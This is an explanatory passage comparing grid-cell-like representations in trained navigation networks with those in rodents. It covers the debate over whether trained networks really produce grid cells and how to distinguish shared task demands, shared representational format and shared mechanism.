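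A one-dimensional example shows why a repeating code helps. Suppose a rat runs along a track with positions numbered 0 to 14. With one cell for each position, it would need 15 cells. It would need only eight if one group of three cells repeated every three positions and another group of five repeated every five. Position 7, for example, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 5, and no other position on the track gives the same pair. To register a step forward, the rat only has to advance each group by one, from (1, 2) to (2, 3) in this case, and the same procedure works anywhere on the track.

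This code is compositional because its two parts together determine the position, but a part such as "one more than a multiple of three" has little in common with a word.

In 2018, Banino and colleagues reported that a network trained to track its position developed units resembling the grid cells in rats' brains. They then built the network into a navigation agent. The result suggested that the agent and rats had independently arrived at the same solution, although the grid-like units came from supervised training on the correct position rather than from reward.

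In the 2022 paper *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how often training networks to estimate their position produces grid-like units. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs and settings. Most learned to estimate their position to within 10 cm, but few developed grid-like units, even though the researchers counted a network as possibly having them if a single unit passed the threshold. They also focused on settings close to those that had produced grids before, so the proportion among all reasonable settings may be even lower.

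Whether grids appeared depended mainly on how the network had to output its position. No grids appeared when it had to give coordinates, or when each output unit had to be most active at one location, with activity falling off smoothly around it. Grids appeared when the target activity had a peak surrounded by a region of inhibition, but only for a particular version of this shape. Real place cells don't have such a surround.

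The surround gives the target a dominant spacing, which favours a repeating code. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the width of the target peak set the spacing of the grid. Modellers who chose the width were therefore also choosing the spacing, so the spacing wasn't a prediction about brains. Nearly all the networks also developed only one grid module, whereas animals have several.

Several earlier papers described one formula for the target, but their code used another. Schaeffer and colleagues got no grids when they used the formula as described, with equal weights on the peak and the surround. They also report that Banino and colleagues' type of target, which had no surround, produced no grids unless training included dropout, which randomly switches off some units. Other researchers had already argued that the hexagonal patterns in Banino and colleagues' study looked no different from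 smoothed noise.

The dispute continued through several rounds of replies. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, concluded that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, are less concerned about the need for careful tuning, because the brain could use the right settings. They see the unrealistic surround as a more serious problem.

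Dorrell and Whittington nevertheless think the literature now largely agrees that models produce several modules of grid cells when they combine path integration with a precise position code that a nonlinear decoder can read and with biological limits such as low, nonnegative firing rates. This is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' results, since path integration can be a necessary part of the explanation without being sufficient.

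### Shared demands, formats and mechanisms

When an agent's representations do resemble an animal's, the resemblance might support any of three conclusions:

- Shared task demands: both systems need the same information.
- Shared format: both build their representations from the same kinds of parts and combine them in the same way.
- Shared mechanism: both produce and use the representations by the same process.

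Task demands are enough to explain many resemblances between agents and animals. Any system that navigates must keep some record of its position, so finding such a record in both an agent and a rat does not show whether they represent position in the same way. Even similar geometry in their representations may reflect the task, since practising several tasks that depend on colour could lead both networks and monkeys to reuse one code for colour across those tasks.

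To show that two systems share a format, researchers need a task that can be solved using more than one format and a test that distinguishes those formats. Kumar and colleagues used boards to distinguish rules from statistics. Researchers can also change the environment after learning. Suppose an agent walks from room A to room B to room C and, instead of a map, stores how soon it expects to visit each room. Starting from A, with a discount of 0.9 per step, it stores 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for C.

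If C contains a reward of 1, the agent values the route at 0.81. If the reward doubles, the agent can immediately update this value to 1.62. But if someone locks the door between B and C, the agent still expects to reach C until experience corrects the stored number. An agent with a map could delete the connection as soon as it learned about the door. The two agents might behave identically until the door was locked, so comparing a rat with them only before then would not show which format the rat uses.

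Claiming a shared mechanism requires evidence about the system's inner workings. For grid cells, the best evidence comes from models designed by hand, not from trained networks. In these models, some cells respond to both a lattice of positions and a direction of movement, and they pass activity to cells whose lattices are shifted in that direction. Dorrell and Whittington report that rodents have such cells and that estimates of the connections between them match the predicted shift. They also describe an experiment in which removing a type of receptor disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and worsened the animals' path integration.

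Researchers could look for the same evidence in a trained agent. They would need to find units that shift activity in the direction of movement, check that the weights connect them in the right pattern, and then remove those units. If the agent lost track of its position but could still recognise walls and objects, it would resemble the rodents in how it responds to an intervention as well as in the shape of its activity.
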